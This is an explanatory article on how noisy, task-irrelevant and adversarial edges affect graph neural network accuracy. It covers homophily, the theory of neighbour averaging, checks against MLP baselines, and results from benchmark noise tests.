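# Robustness of graph neural networks to noisy and task-irrelevant edges

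## How a graph neural network uses edges, and which edges count as noise

A graph is a set of items (nodes) and the links between pairs of them (edges). Scientific papers linked by citations form a graph, as do proteins that bind to each other and firms that trade with each other. A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that makes predictions from graphs. It computes a representation of each node, which is a list of numbers, by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks in Real world* (Ju, Yi and colleagues, 2024) lists applications including product recommendation at Alibaba, content recommendation at Pinterest, and drug discovery.

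Combining information from neighbours helps when linked nodes are similar in what the model has to predict. When an edge is wrong or irrelevant to the prediction, this step mixes in information from a node that should not affect the result. Researchers studying robustness measure how much such edges reduce accuracy, and look for ways to remove them or to build models that are less affected by them. The usual baseline is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network that takes the node features as input and ignores all edges.

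### Message passing and the GCN layer

A matrix X holds the features of the n nodes, with one row per node. In Cora, a small citation graph, each node is a paper, and its row has 1,433 entries that record which words the paper contains. The adjacency matrix A holds the edges. It is an n × n table with a 1 in row i and column j if nodes i and j share an edge, and a 0 otherwise. Some nodes also have a label, such as the paper's topic.

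Most GNNs work by message passing. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) showed that at least eight earlier models fit one two-step scheme. First, each node adds up "messages" from its neighbours, where a message is a function of the two nodes' current representations and any edge features. Then an update function combines that sum with the node's old representation to give the new one. Repeating the two steps carries information further across the graph.

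The standard simple case is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One GCN layer takes a weighted average over a node and its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix of trained weights, and applies a simple non-linear function. For all nodes at once:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

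Here $H^{(l)}$ holds the node representations at layer l, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra edge from every node to itself, so that a node keeps part of its own features. $\tilde{D}$ is a diagonal matrix containing each node's degree $\tilde{d}$, which is its number of edges, including the extra one. Training adjusts the weights $W^{(l)}$, and σ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single node v, the product of the first four matrices is a sum of node representations in which neighbour u has the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v \tilde{d}_u}$.

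Those weights depend only on degrees. Training changes W, which acts on all nodes alike, but a GCN has no parameter that could reduce the weight of one particular edge. In the general message-passing scheme, a message may depend on both end nodes, so a network can reduce the weight of particular edges, and many of the defences against bad edges do this.

Kipf and Welling mostly used two layers, so a false edge brings in the features of the false neighbour and, through the second layer, those of that neighbour's own neighbours. GraphSAGE, from *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec, 2017), somewhat limits how much this dilutes a node's own features. It concatenates the node's own representation with the neighbourhood average instead of including it in the average, which gave significantly better results in the paper's tests.

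### A small numerical example

Suppose every node belongs to class A or class B and has a single feature, whose values centre on +1 in class A and −1 in class B. A sensible classifier puts its boundary at zero. Node v belongs to class A, but its value is only 0.2. It has four neighbours, all in class A, with values 1.4, 0.6, 1.1 and 0.9. Leaving W and σ aside, the average over v and its neighbours is (0.2 + 4.0) / 5 = 0.84, which is much further from the boundary than 0.2.

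If we add two edges from v to class B nodes with values −1.2 and −0.8, the average falls to (4.2 − 2.0) / 7, or about 0.31. This still puts v on the right side of the boundary, and slightly farther from it than v's own feature alone would, but most of the benefit of averaging is gone. A third such edge, to a node with value −1.0, lowers the average to 0.15, which is worse than using no edges at all. Two more edges like the third push v across the boundary.

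The exact GCN weights change these figures. If each neighbour has four edges, counting the one to v, the result is again 0.84 before the two extra edges are added and 0.37 afterwards. If the two class B nodes have no other edges, the result afterwards is only 0.17, because the formula gives more weight to neighbours of low degree. Other things being equal, a link from a newly created account with no other contacts does more damage to a GCN than a link from an account with many contacts.

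### The two tasks, and fixed versus unseen graphs

In node classification, the model receives a graph with labels on some of the nodes and predicts the labels of the rest. Kipf and Welling used only 20 labelled papers per class for training, but the model also had the features of all papers and all the citations between them. In link prediction, the model receives some of the edges and predicts whether other pairs of nodes are linked. The known edges serve as both input and training labels, so a false edge corrupts both.

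Kipf and Welling's citation experiments use the transductive setting, with one fixed graph in which the test papers and their edges are already present during training. In the inductive setting, the model has to handle nodes or whole graphs that were absent in training. GraphSAGE can do so because it learns a function for combining features instead of storing a separate representation for each node. A method for cleaning a graph can carry over to a new graph if it scores each edge from the features of its two end nodes, but not if it fits one number to each edge of the training graph. The distinction also matters for attacks, since an attacker may change the graph before training (poisoning) or only after it (evasion).

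### Homophily, and the datasets that recur

Homophily is the tendency of edges to join nodes of the same class. The simplest measure is the share of edges that do so:

$$h = \frac{\text{number of edges whose two ends have the same class}}{\text{number of edges}}$$

Heterophily is the opposite tendency, where edges mostly join nodes of different classes. In the example above, the two extra edges lowered the share of same-class edges around v from 4/4 to 4/6. Lim, Hohne and colleagues (2021), in *Large Scale Learning on Non-Homophilous Graphs*, point out that h should be compared with its value for random edges. With C classes of equal size, random edges give h of about 1/C, so an h of 0.5 means no relation between edges and classes if there are two classes, but a strong one if there are ten. h can also be misleadingly high when class sizes are very unequal. If 99% of nodes belong to one class,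 nearly every edge joins nodes of the same class even when the edges are random. Theoretical work often uses the contextual stochastic block model, a random graph model that lets researchers directly set the probability of an edge within and between classes.

Five datasets come up again and again in tests of robustness:

| Dataset | What it is | Nodes | Edges | Target | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
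| Cora | Papers linked by citations | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 topics | 0.81 |
| Citeseer | Papers linked by citations | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 topics | 0.74 |
| Pubmed | Papers linked by citations | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 topics | 0.80 |
| PPI | Protein interactions, 24 graphs of different human tissues | 56,944 | 818,716 | 121 labels, several per protein | – |
| ogbn-arxiv | Computer science papers linked by citations | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 subject areas | 0.66 |

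The counts for Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed come from Kipf and Welling. The homophily values come from Lim and colleagues, who list slightly fewer edges (5,278 for Cora). PPI is the standard inductive test. Hamilton and colleagues trained on 20 of its graphs and kept two for validation and two for testing. *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Neural Sparsification* (Zheng, Zong and colleagues, 2020) gives the edge total.

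The small citation graphs are convenient but provide weak evidence. *Open Graph Benchmark* (Hu, Fey and colleagues, 2020) cites an audit which found that 42% of the nodes in Cora and 62% of those in Citeseer leak information between features and labels, and that 5% of Citeseer's nodes are duplicates. It also reports that different GNNs score statistically almost the same on these graphs. The benchmark's own ogbn-arxiv graph is larger and splits papers by date, with models trained on papers up to 2017 and tested on papers from 2019 onwards.

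### False, irrelevant and planted edges

Some edges record a relation that does not exist. Protein-interaction data are a well-studied case. In a yeast two-hybrid assay, biologists attach two proteins to the two halves of a molecular switch. If the proteins bind, the halves come together and turn on a reporter gene. But one of the proteins can also activate the gene directly, which produces an edge between proteins that never interact. *Protein–Protein Interactions More Conserved within Species than across Species* cites an early estimate that about half of the hits in large assays of this type were false. Such estimates are hard to make because independent screens often find few interactions in common, and this low overlap could mean either many false hits or many missed interactions, as Huang, Jedynak and Bader (2007) explain in *Where Have All the Interactions Gone?*

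Banks, Boanca and colleagues (2015), in *Proteins interacting with cloning scars*, identified one cause of false edges. In the method they examined, researchers tag a "bait" protein, extract it from cells and identify whatever comes out with it. A commercial gene library left an extra amino acid at the end of each bait, and on some baits this created a short sequence that other cell proteins stuck to. Ordinary control experiments may miss the error because it depends on the bait.

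In 2026, *Experimental assessment of AI-based interactome mapping* found that high-quality direct interactions make up only about 5% of the 200,000 yeast protein pairs in manually curated databases. Many of the other pairs are proteins that belong to the same larger complex without touching, so an edge between them is an error only if the graph is meant to record direct contact.

Software that extracts facts from text makes a different kind of mistake, such as an edge that records Boston as the capital of the USA. Kabal, Harzallah and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Robustness of Graph Self-Supervised Learning to Real-World Noise*. They note that most robustness studies instead add or delete edges artificially in clean graphs. Good results on those graphs may not carry over to graphs with natural errors. They also found that removing statements that a language model judged unsupported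 could make predictions worse, so a false edge is not always harmful.

Other edges, called task-irrelevant, are correct but carry no useful information about the target. Zheng and colleagues use a financial graph of 95,544 organisations and 963,468 edges for real transactions between them, where the task is to identify promising investments. Two firms may trade for reasons unrelated to the prospects of either. A GCN on the full graph reached an AUC of 0.564, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding a second network that learned to drop edges raised this to 0.610. This is consistent with many of the transactions being irrelevant, but without an MLP baseline we can't tell whether the remaining edges were useful. A toy graph in the same paper is a clearer case because it connects each node to ten others at random, so the edges have no relation to the two classes. A two-layer GCN on this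 graph separated the classes no better than the raw features did.

Finally, someone may create adversarial edges, which are meant to make the model err. These edges can record real events, such as a fraudster buying from honest sellers or befriending ordinary users. Lim and colleagues mention that such connections can fool detection systems in social and transaction networks. They describe a general pattern and do not measure a particular attack, so the problem is less well documented than false protein interactions. An attacker may also remove edges, for instance by cutting visible ties to known accomplices.

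A biologist can check for a false edge in a protein network by repeating the experiment to see whether the two proteins bind. Checking a transaction record won't reveal that the edge is irrelevant to the task, because the record is accurate. An attacker, unlike a faulty assay, can choose edges that a given filter will let through.

### The same edge can be noise for one target and signal for another

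Whether an edge is irrelevant depends on what the model is predicting. A firm's payments to its landlord probably hold little information about its growth, but a good deal about its location. Researchers have used the same papers and citations in the arXiv citation graph to predict two different things, which allows a direct comparison of how relevant the edges are to each.

When the target is subject area, homophily is 0.66, and Hu and colleagues report 71.7% accuracy for a GCN against 55.5% for the MLP baseline. Lim and colleagues kept the graph but changed the target to year of publication, in five classes. Homophily drops to 0.222, close to the 0.2 that random edges would give with classes of equal size. On this target, SGC, a simplified GCN that averages the neighbours' features once and then fits a linear classifier, reached 32.8% accuracy, below the MLP's 36.7%. The linear classifier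 may account for some of that gap, but the result is what one would expect if the citations were noise.

The citations contain plenty of information about dates, even though they rarely join papers from the same period, because papers mostly cite earlier work. A full GCN reached 46.0% on the same task, and a simple classifier that used only the edges, with no features, reached 54.0%. Cleaning this graph by deleting every edge between different classes would remove most of that information along with about three quarters of the edges.

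## Checking whether the edges help the prediction

As the arXiv citations illustrate, homophily alone is not enough to tell whether edges help a prediction. A good first step in making a GNN robust is therefore to train an MLP and a GCN on the same data and compare their accuracy. If the MLP does as well, dropping the edges may be better than cleaning them.

### Running the comparison

Both models should use the same training, validation and test nodes, preferably over several random splits, because on a small graph a lucky split can affect the result more than the choice of model. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) compared the two models on nine graphs, with ten splits of each graph and ten random starts per split.

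Both models also need equally thorough tuning of settings such as depth, width and learning rate, since a badly tuned MLP makes the edges look useful. On Amazon Computers, a graph of products that customers often buy together, earlier work had reported 44.9% accuracy for an MLP and 82.6% for a GCN. Katsman, Lou and Gilbert (2024), in *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks*, searched systematically for better MLP settings and also reached 82.6%.

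Recent papers still report low MLP figures. *Neural Message Passing on Structural Interaction Graphs for Fully-Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2026) lists 58.3% for an MLP on Amazon Computers, next to 84.7% for a GCN. Different splits may explain part of the gap between 58.3% and 82.6%, which is another reason to run both models oneself. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 peer-reviewed papers. Of the papers analysed, 67.1% had at least one result significantly worse than a value already on record for the same method.

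For link prediction, the MLP baseline scores a pair of nodes from their features alone. Katsman and colleagues tuned an MLP and a GCN on three social graphs from Twitch and Facebook. The MLP's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.60, and the GCN's was between 0.83 and 0.91, so the known edges help predict the missing ones on these graphs.

The next step for node classification is to compute homophily and compare it with the value for random edges. This takes many labels. With 140 labelled papers out of 2,708, as in Kipf and Welling's experiments on Cora, only about 14 of the 5,278 edges would have a label at both ends if the labelled papers were a random sample, giving the estimate a standard error of about 0.1. Filling in the missing labels with a GCN's predictions is risky because a GCN tends to give neighbours similar predictions, which inflates the homophily estimate.

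### When averaging over neighbours helps

The contextual stochastic block model (CSBM) makes it possible to calculate how good the edges have to be. In its simplest version, half of the nodes belong to class +1 and half to class −1. Two nodes of the same class share an edge with probability p, and two nodes of different classes with probability q. Each node has one feature, equal to its class times μ, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. In a large graph of this kind, the share of same-class edges is h = p/(p+q). It is convenient to rescale this share as

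$$s = \frac{p-q}{p+q} = 2h - 1$$

so that s is 1 if all edges join nodes of the same class, 0 if the edges have no relation to class, and −1 if all edges join nodes of different classes.

Take a node of class +1 with d neighbours. Each neighbour belongs to class +1 with probability h and to class −1 otherwise, so its expected feature is sμ. The feature varies around this value for two reasons. The noise contributes a variance of σ². The neighbour's unknown class contributes μ²(1−s²), because a variable that is either +1 or −1 and has mean s has variance 1−s². Averaging over d neighbours leaves the mean unchanged and divides the variance by d:

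$$\text{mean} = s\mu, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2(1-s^2)}{d}$$

A classifier with its boundary at zero gets a node right from its own feature with probability Φ(μ/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If we treat the neighbour average as Gaussian as well, the classifier gets the node right from that average with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s\mu\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\mu^2(1-s^2)}}\right)$$

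With μ = σ = 1, features alone give Φ(1), or about 84% accuracy. For d = 16, the neighbour average gives:

| Same-class edges | s | Accuracy from the neighbour average |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 97% |
| 67% | 0.34 | 84% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 72% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

These figures use a Gaussian approximation. The true distribution is a mixture, because the number of same-class neighbours varies from node to node. The approximation is good here, as summing over all possible numbers of same-class neighbours gives 96.7% and 71.7% for the 80% and 60% rows.

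Setting the two accuracies equal gives the break-even point. Averaging beats the node's own feature when

$$s^2 > \frac{\sigma^2+\mu^2}{d\,\sigma^2+\mu^2}$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 2/17, so s must exceed 0.34, which means that more than about 67% of the edges must join nodes of the same class. This threshold falls as degree rises, from 82% for nodes with four neighbours to 57% for nodes with a hundred.

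The break-even share also depends on the features. If σ falls to 0.5, features alone give 98% accuracy and the break-even share at d = 16 rises to 75%. As σ approaches zero, the break-even share approaches 100%, because averaging has no noise to remove and can only mix in features from the wrong class. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Influence of Topology on Graph Learning Tasks*, saw this in simulated graphs with the same size and number of edges as Cora. The MLP was more accurate than the GCN when feature noise was close to zero, and the gap was wider when more edges connected different classes. As the noise grew, the GCN's accuracy fell more slowly than the MLP's, and the GCN became the more accurate model.

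Published theorems show the same general pattern. Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2021), in *Graph Convolution for Semi-Supervised Classification*, proved that averaging lets a linear classifier separate classes whose means are closer together, by a factor of roughly the square root of the average degree. They warn that averaging can hurt if the graph is very noisy and the features are not. Ma, Shah and colleagues give a simpler condition, d > 1/s², which would put the break-even share in the example at 62.5%. This figure is too low because their variance leaves out the term for the neighbour's unknown class. With that term included, accuracy at a 62.5% share is 76%, below the 84% from features alone.

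A model can use both the neighbour average and the node's own feature. A GCN includes the node itself in the average, with a weight of 1/17 if all nodes have 16 neighbours. When 60% of edges join nodes of the same class, this raises accuracy from 72% with the neighbours alone to 77%, which is still worse than ignoring the edges. A model that can weight the node's own feature and the neighbour average separately does better because, given the node's class, its own noise is independent of its neighbours' features. The best linear combination reaches about 88%.

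So between 50% and 67%, the edges contain useful information that a GCN would fail to use, and a GCN that scores below an MLP does not prove that the edges are noise. Before discarding the edges, it is worth training a third model that keeps a node's own features separate from the neighbourhood average, as GraphSAGE does.

### Low homophily is not the same as noise

The break-even condition contains s², so the sign of s does not matter. If only 20% of edges join nodes of the same class, the neighbour average has mean −0.6μ instead of 0.6μ. A classifier that reverses its answer is again about 97% accurate, and a GCN can learn this reversal from the labels.

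Ma, Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a graph in which every edge joins a blue node to an orange one. Blue nodes have the feature 0 and orange nodes have the feature 1. Averaging over neighbours swaps the 0s and 1s, so the classes remain perfectly separate.

With more than two classes, whether edges help the prediction depends on whether each class has its own typical mix of neighbours. Ma, Shah and colleagues tested this by adding cross-class edges to Cora. They arranged the seven topics in a ring and added edges only between papers from adjacent topics. As they added edges, homophily fell from 0.81 to 0.25. The GCN's accuracy first fell, because the new edges blurred the original pattern, and then rose as the new pattern became dominant. At a homophily of 0.25 it reached 86%, higher than on the original graph.

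They then repeated the experiment but sent some of the new edges to a randomly chosen other topic. At the same homophily of 0.25, accuracy was lower when more of the new edges were random. When most of them were random, accuracy fell as edges were added and never recovered. Homophily was the same however many of the new edges were random, so it could not be used to tell the useful edges from the noisy ones.

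A better statistic compares nodes by the labels of their neighbours. Each node gets a list of how many of its neighbours belong to each class, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar they are. If the lists are clearly more similar for pairs of nodes in the same class than for pairs in different classes, the edges carry information about class, even if few of them join nodes of the same class.

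On real graphs, this statistic matched the results fairly well. Chameleon and Squirrel have five classes and homophily of 0.23 and 0.22, close to what random edges would give. Yet the GCN scored 68.0% on Chameleon against 48.1% for the MLP, and 54.5% on Squirrel against 31.7%. In Chameleon, nodes of the same class have more similar neighbourhoods than nodes of different classes. In Actor, neighbourhoods are about equally similar within and between classes, and the GCN scored below the MLP.

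Ritzert lists small size and leakage of test data among the faults of these older heterophilic datasets, and recommends newer ones such as Roman-Empire and Tolokers. The large gains on Chameleon and Squirrel may therefore be partly an artefact, but the Cora experiment does not depend on these datasets.

### Benchmarks that barely need their edges

Katsman and colleagues applied the MLP check to seven of the most widely used benchmark graphs. They concluded that five gain little from their edges: Amazon Computers, Amazon Photo, Coauthor CS, Coauthor Physics and Pubmed. A substantial gap remained on Cora and Citeseer.

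Their main tables compare a tuned MLP with GNN results copied from earlier papers, which favours the MLP. On Pubmed, for example, they list 86.8% for the tuned MLP and 78.8% for a GCN. Ma, Shah and colleagues ran both models on the same splits and found 87.8% for the MLP and 88.5% for the GCN. This small advantage for the GCN supports the conclusion about Pubmed but not the size of the reversal.

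A second experiment by Katsman and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They tuned both models and gradually increased the number of features. With 100 of the 767 features of Amazon Computers, the GCN was already above 85% and the MLP was more than 30 points behind. With all 767, the gap was less than 6 points. On Pubmed the gap closed completely. On Coauthor CS, the MLP overtook the GCN once it had 5,000 of the 6,805 features. On Cora the gap stayed between 15 and 20 points from 600 features upwards.

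The edges in Amazon Computers are therefore informative, but most of their information is also in the full set of features. Such edges can still make predictions more robust if many features are missing or unreliable when the model is used. What counts as "little" also depends on the error rate. The tuned MLP misclassifies 17.4% of products, so a gap of just under six points would equal about a third of its errors.

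Ritzert's leaderboard supports the same conclusion for the older heterophilic graphs. In 57.3% of papers with results on Cornell, a graph of 183 nodes, the best known MLP outperforms every other kind of method in the paper. That MLP may come from any paper and any year, which gives it an advantage over results from a single paper. Even so, if the good edges in Cornell hardly help, a robustness test on it can reveal little about how a model handles bad ones. Among the 2025 conference papers in Ritzert's analysis that used at least one of five common groups of benchmarks, 42.4% still reported results on these older heterophilic graphs.

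Edges are also essential in many graphs, including ogbn-arxiv with subject area as the target. *Neural Message Passing on Structural Interaction Graphs for Fully-Inductive Graph Neural Networks* lists 63.1% for a GCN and 23.1% for an MLP on a graph of Brazilian airports. Experiments with *TabGraphs*, a benchmark whose nodes have both numerical and categorical features, showed that GNNs often improve predictions on such data too.

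Sometimes a model needs the edges only during training. *Distilling Graph Geometry* (2026) reports 58.5% accuracy on Citeseer for an MLP and 70.5% for GraphSAGE, a GNN. Training the MLP to imitate the GNN's outputs, called distillation, raised its accuracy to 71.2%, and the paper's own version of distillation raised it to 74.5%. On ogbn-arxiv, however, the distilled MLP was 6.2 points less accurate than GraphSAGE. A distilled MLP uses no edges when it makes predictions, so an attacker who changes edges after training can't affect it, although edges planted before training still can.

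### Stable accuracy can mean that the model ignores the edges

If damaging the graph barely changes a model's accuracy, the model may be robust, or it may not have been using the graph. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues, 2025) reports examples of both.

Coşkun and colleagues' real task was to classify cancer subtypes. Each patient is one graph, which the model classifies as a whole. The nodes are mostly genes, and their features are measurements from that patient's tumour. The edges come from databases of known interactions and are the same for every patient. Coşkun and colleagues tested two published GNNs designed for this task, and logistic regression, which did not use the edges, was more accurate than either. Removing every edge left the GNNs' accuracy almost unchanged, and the one exception they note was a drop of 1.4%.

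One of these GNNs originally appeared to beat an MLP by about five points. But the GNN contained an MLP with two hidden layers, while the MLP it was compared with had three. Coşkun and colleagues found that an MLP with two hidden layers alone roughly matched the full GNN, so the apparent benefit of the edges probably came from the difference between the two MLPs.

Coşkun and colleagues then built a synthetic task in which the edges were certain to help. The graph has 32 nodes in two clusters of 16. Every pair of nodes within a cluster shares an edge, which makes 240 edges, and no edges connect the clusters. In each sample, one cluster is "active", and its features come from a slightly different distribution that overlaps about 90% with the inactive cluster's. The model has to identify the active cluster. The GNNs were more accurate than the models without edges, and their accuracy stayed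 stable when the researchers removed up to 30% of the edges at random or added up to 40% more.

These percentages don't measure how well GNNs tolerate noisy edges in general, because such edges do unusually little harm in this graph. Each node starts with 15 neighbours that all carry the same signal. Removing 30% of the edges leaves an average of 10.5 neighbours, all still in the right cluster, and increases the random variation in a neighbourhood average by only about 20%. The GNNs also had three layers, and most nodes could still reach the rest of their cluster within three steps.

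The added edges all ran between clusters, since there were no unlinked pairs within them. The models tolerated an extra 40%, or 96 edges. An average node then had 15 neighbours in its own cluster and six in the other, so 71% of the edges were still within clusters. With 50% added, which lowers that share to 67%, some training runs failed, and with 80% added every run ended near chance. The 67% happens to match the break-even point in the CSBM example, but the cause is different. Accuracy in the CSBM falls gradually, whereas here the models stopped learning at all. Coşkun and colleagues attribute this to over-smoothing, where repeated averaging makes all nodes look alike.

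Cora has fewer than four neighbours per node and a homophily of 0.81. Adding 40% more edges, all between different topics, would reduce its homophily to 0.58. The synthetic result does not suggest that a GCN would tolerate the added edges.

Errors concentrated on a few nodes did more damage than errors spread at random, even in the synthetic graph. Moving three nodes into the wrong cluster made the GCN perform worse than the MLP, and so did cutting all the edges of two nodes. If each moved node links to all members of its new cluster, about 19% of the edges are wrong, whereas 29% wrong edges had no visible effect when spread at random. Real errors are often concentrated in this way, like the false interactions of one faulty bait protein.

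Retraining the GNN with all edges removed, and again with the edges randomly rewired, is therefore a useful addition to the basic check. If accuracy does not fall, the model was not using the edges, and its stability under smaller changes is not evidence of robustness.

### What each result means for the next step

If the MLP matches both the GCN and a model that keeps a node's own features separate, the simplest robust choice is the MLP, because it doesn't read edges and so false or planted ones cannot affect it. The main reason to keep the graph would be that features may be missing or less reliable in use than in testing. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend that graph benchmarks always include a tuned baseline that uses only features, or one that uses a graph built from feature similarity. Comparing against the second baseline shows whether the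 recorded edges add anything that the features could not supply.

If the GCN scores below the MLP but the third model scores above the MLP, the edges are informative and plain averaging is the problem. Changing the architecture is then the first thing to try. Reducing the weight of bad edges may also work if the features are good enough to identify them. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for the CSBM.

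If the GCN is more accurate than the MLP and homophily is high, the edges help on average, but some may still do harm. In the CSBM example with 60% same-class edges, removing exactly the cross-class edges would raise the accuracy of the neighbour average from 72% to 99.9%. Nobody can do this perfectly without already knowing the classes, but the example shows how much accuracy could improve with cleaner edges. The next step is to measure how much bad edges harm this model.

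If the GCN is more accurate and homophily is close to or below its value for random edges, the cross-class edges are probably the useful ones, as they were for predicting publication year. In that case, cleaning methods that delete edges between dissimilar nodes are a poor choice.

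## Measuring the damage done by random and by adversarial edges

Researchers usually measure how much bad edges harm a GNN by adding them to a graph on which it works well. They connect unlinked nodes at random, train the model on the damaged graph, and repeat this with more edges to plot accuracy against noise. In *Curriculum Learning for Graph Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2023) added random edges to Cora and Citeseer in amounts from 10% to 100% of the original number. The resulting curve shows how much accuracy a model loses to random errors. An attacker who looks for the most harmful edges can cause far more damage with the same number.

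Zhang and colleagues call their random edges an adversarial attack, although the choice of edges does not depend on the model. Readers who see a claim of robustness to "structural attacks" therefore need to check whether the edges were random.

### Choices in the noise test

Some tests delete edges to imitate an incomplete graph, and others add edges to imitate a graph with false ones. Deleting edges can lower a retrained GCN's accuracy only to that of an MLP, because a GCN with no edges is an MLP and can still learn from the features. But adding enough bad edges can make a GCN much less accurate than an MLP.

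Results also depend on when researchers damage the graph. If they do it before training, the model can adapt to the noise, but the bad edges also distort what it learns. This setup better imitates a protein database that contained errors from the start. If they do it after training, the weights stay fixed, so the model has no chance to adapt. This is closer to a social network that gains fake links while the model is in use.

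Most tests express the amount of noise as a share of the existing edges, so the same percentage can mean very different numbers of edges per node on different graphs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, used a version of Cora with 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, where 20% is 1,014 edges, or about 0.4 per node. They also used FB100, a Facebook friendship network with 2,032 nodes and 78,733 edges, where 20% is almost eight edges per node. A count per node is more informative when a test concerns particular nodes. In their main tests of this kind, Zhu and colleagues allowed as many changes as the node had edges.

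A smaller problem is that software often stores each edge in both directions, which is why some papers list 10,556 edges for Cora and others 5,278. Adding new node pairs equal to 20% of the larger count adds 40% noise.

It also helps to draw the MLP's accuracy as a horizontal line on the same plot. Beyond the noise level where the GNN's curve crosses this line, the MLP, which ignores the edges, is more accurate.

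### How far random edges lower homophily

The effect of random edges on homophily is easy to calculate. Suppose a share h₀ of the original edges join nodes of the same class, and a share c of all random pairs do. After adding new edges equal to a fraction r of the original number, the share is

$$h(r) = \frac{h_0 + r\,c}{1 + r}$$

In Zhu and colleagues' version of Cora, h₀ is 0.804 and c is about 0.18, compared with the 1/7 it would be if the seven topics were equal in size. The table compares random edges with edges that all join different topics.

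| Edges added | Same-class share, random edges | Same-class share, only cross-class edges |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 75% | 73% |
| 20% | 70% | 67% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% |
| 100% | 49% | 40% |

Even when random edges make up half of the graph, the share of edges that join nodes of the same class is far above its chance level of 18%. Random deletion leaves this share at about 80% no matter how many edges are removed, because it removes same-class and different-class edges in proportion. A deletion test is therefore of little use for measuring how falling homophily affects a model.

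Accuracy doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the share of same-class edges. Zhang and colleagues built artificial graphs with ten classes and varied only their homophily. A GCN reached 99.1% accuracy at a homophily of 0.8, 87.2% at 0.5 and 56.5% at 0.2. The first drop of 0.3 in homophily lowered accuracy by 12 points, and the second lowered it by 31. A noise curve that stops at 10% or 20% may therefore end before the steep part begins. The exact figures don't carry over to Cora, because cross-class edges in these graphs mostly join classes that are close together in a fixed order.

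### What tests with random edges have found

Fox and Rajamanickam (2019), in *How Robust Are Graph Neural Networks to Structural Noise?*, ran an early test of this kind. Their artificial graph is a ring of 999 nodes with 333 identical five-node "houses" attached, for a total of 2,664 nodes and 3,996 edges. The model must predict which of six structural positions each node occupies, with node degree as the only feature. They used a graph isomorphism network (GIN), a GNN that sums the neighbours' representations instead of averaging them and is in theory better than a GCN at telling structures apart.

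In one experiment, researchers added random edges at each noise level, retrained the model with 20 labelled nodes per class, and repeated this 50 times. They scored it with macro F1, which combines precision and recall and gives every class equal weight. Without noise, the score was nearly perfect even with one labelled node per class. With 25% more edges, the score fell below 50%, and from 30% onwards it levelled off. At 15% noise, adding labels raised the median score until it levelled off at 70% to 72%, with between 64 and 128 labelled nodes per class.

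The fall was so steep because the added edges affected most nodes, either directly or through their neighbours. At 25% noise there are 999 new edges, so a node gains 0.75 of an edge on average and about 47% of nodes gain none. But GIN also uses a node's neighbours, and the chance that neither a node with three neighbours nor any of those neighbours gains an edge is only about 5%. The labels in this task depend on the exact structure, and each added edge also changes the degrees that serve as features. The house graph is therefore close to a worst case for random noise. In a citation graph, by contrast, a false citation doesn't change the words in a paper.

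Yan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Structure-Feature Alignment via Alternating Optimization for Graph Learning*, measured the effects of inserting and deleting edges on the same graphs. They trained each model on the clean graph and changed the edges only for testing. The table gives accuracy on Citeseer for a GCN and two other GNNs, a graph attention network (GAT) and APPNP. The GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour. APPNP first makes a prediction from each node's own features and then spreads the predictions across the graph in many small steps.

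| Model | Clean | 10% added | 30% added | 50% added | 50% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 58.9% | 56.6% | 52.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% |
| GAT | 60.8% | 56.8% | 50.0% | 47.4% | 59.5% |
| APPNP | 62.1% | 52.1% | 43.6% | 35.6% | 57.2% |

Adding 50% more edges lowered the GCN's accuracy by 10.5 points, while deleting 50% of the edges lowered it by 1.9. Adding edges did more harm than deleting them for all three models, which is plausible. The sizes of the effects are uncertain, though, because the GCN's accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 to 16 points between runs. Its accuracy on the clean graph was also low, at 58.9%, whereas Zhu and colleagues reached 75.3% with a GCN on a slightly smaller version of Citeseer. The low accuracy may be because Yan and colleagues trained every model with a learning rate of 0.1, which is unusually high for these models.

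On Cornell, the GCN's accuracy was 28.9% on the clean graph and 28.6% with 50% more edges. This small drop doesn't show that the GCN is robust, because its accuracy was already too low to fall much.

Several other recent tests only delete edges. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) presents a safety benchmark that covers twelve methods and 25 datasets. Its structural noise test trains a model on the clean graph, freezes it, and then deletes between 5% and 50% of the edges at random. At 50%, averaged over four datasets, DeepWalk and Node2vec lost 9.6 and 9.8 points. Both learn from random walks along the edges and ignore node features, so they have no other information to use when edges are missing. Among models pretrained on many graphs, UniGraph2 lost 1.4 points and OFA lost 5.9.

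These results are useful where links may be missing, but they provide no evidence about false links because the benchmark never inserts an edge. Guo and colleagues also state that adaptive attacks are outside its scope. A model could do well on this test by relying on node features when a node has few neighbours, and still fail when some neighbours are false.

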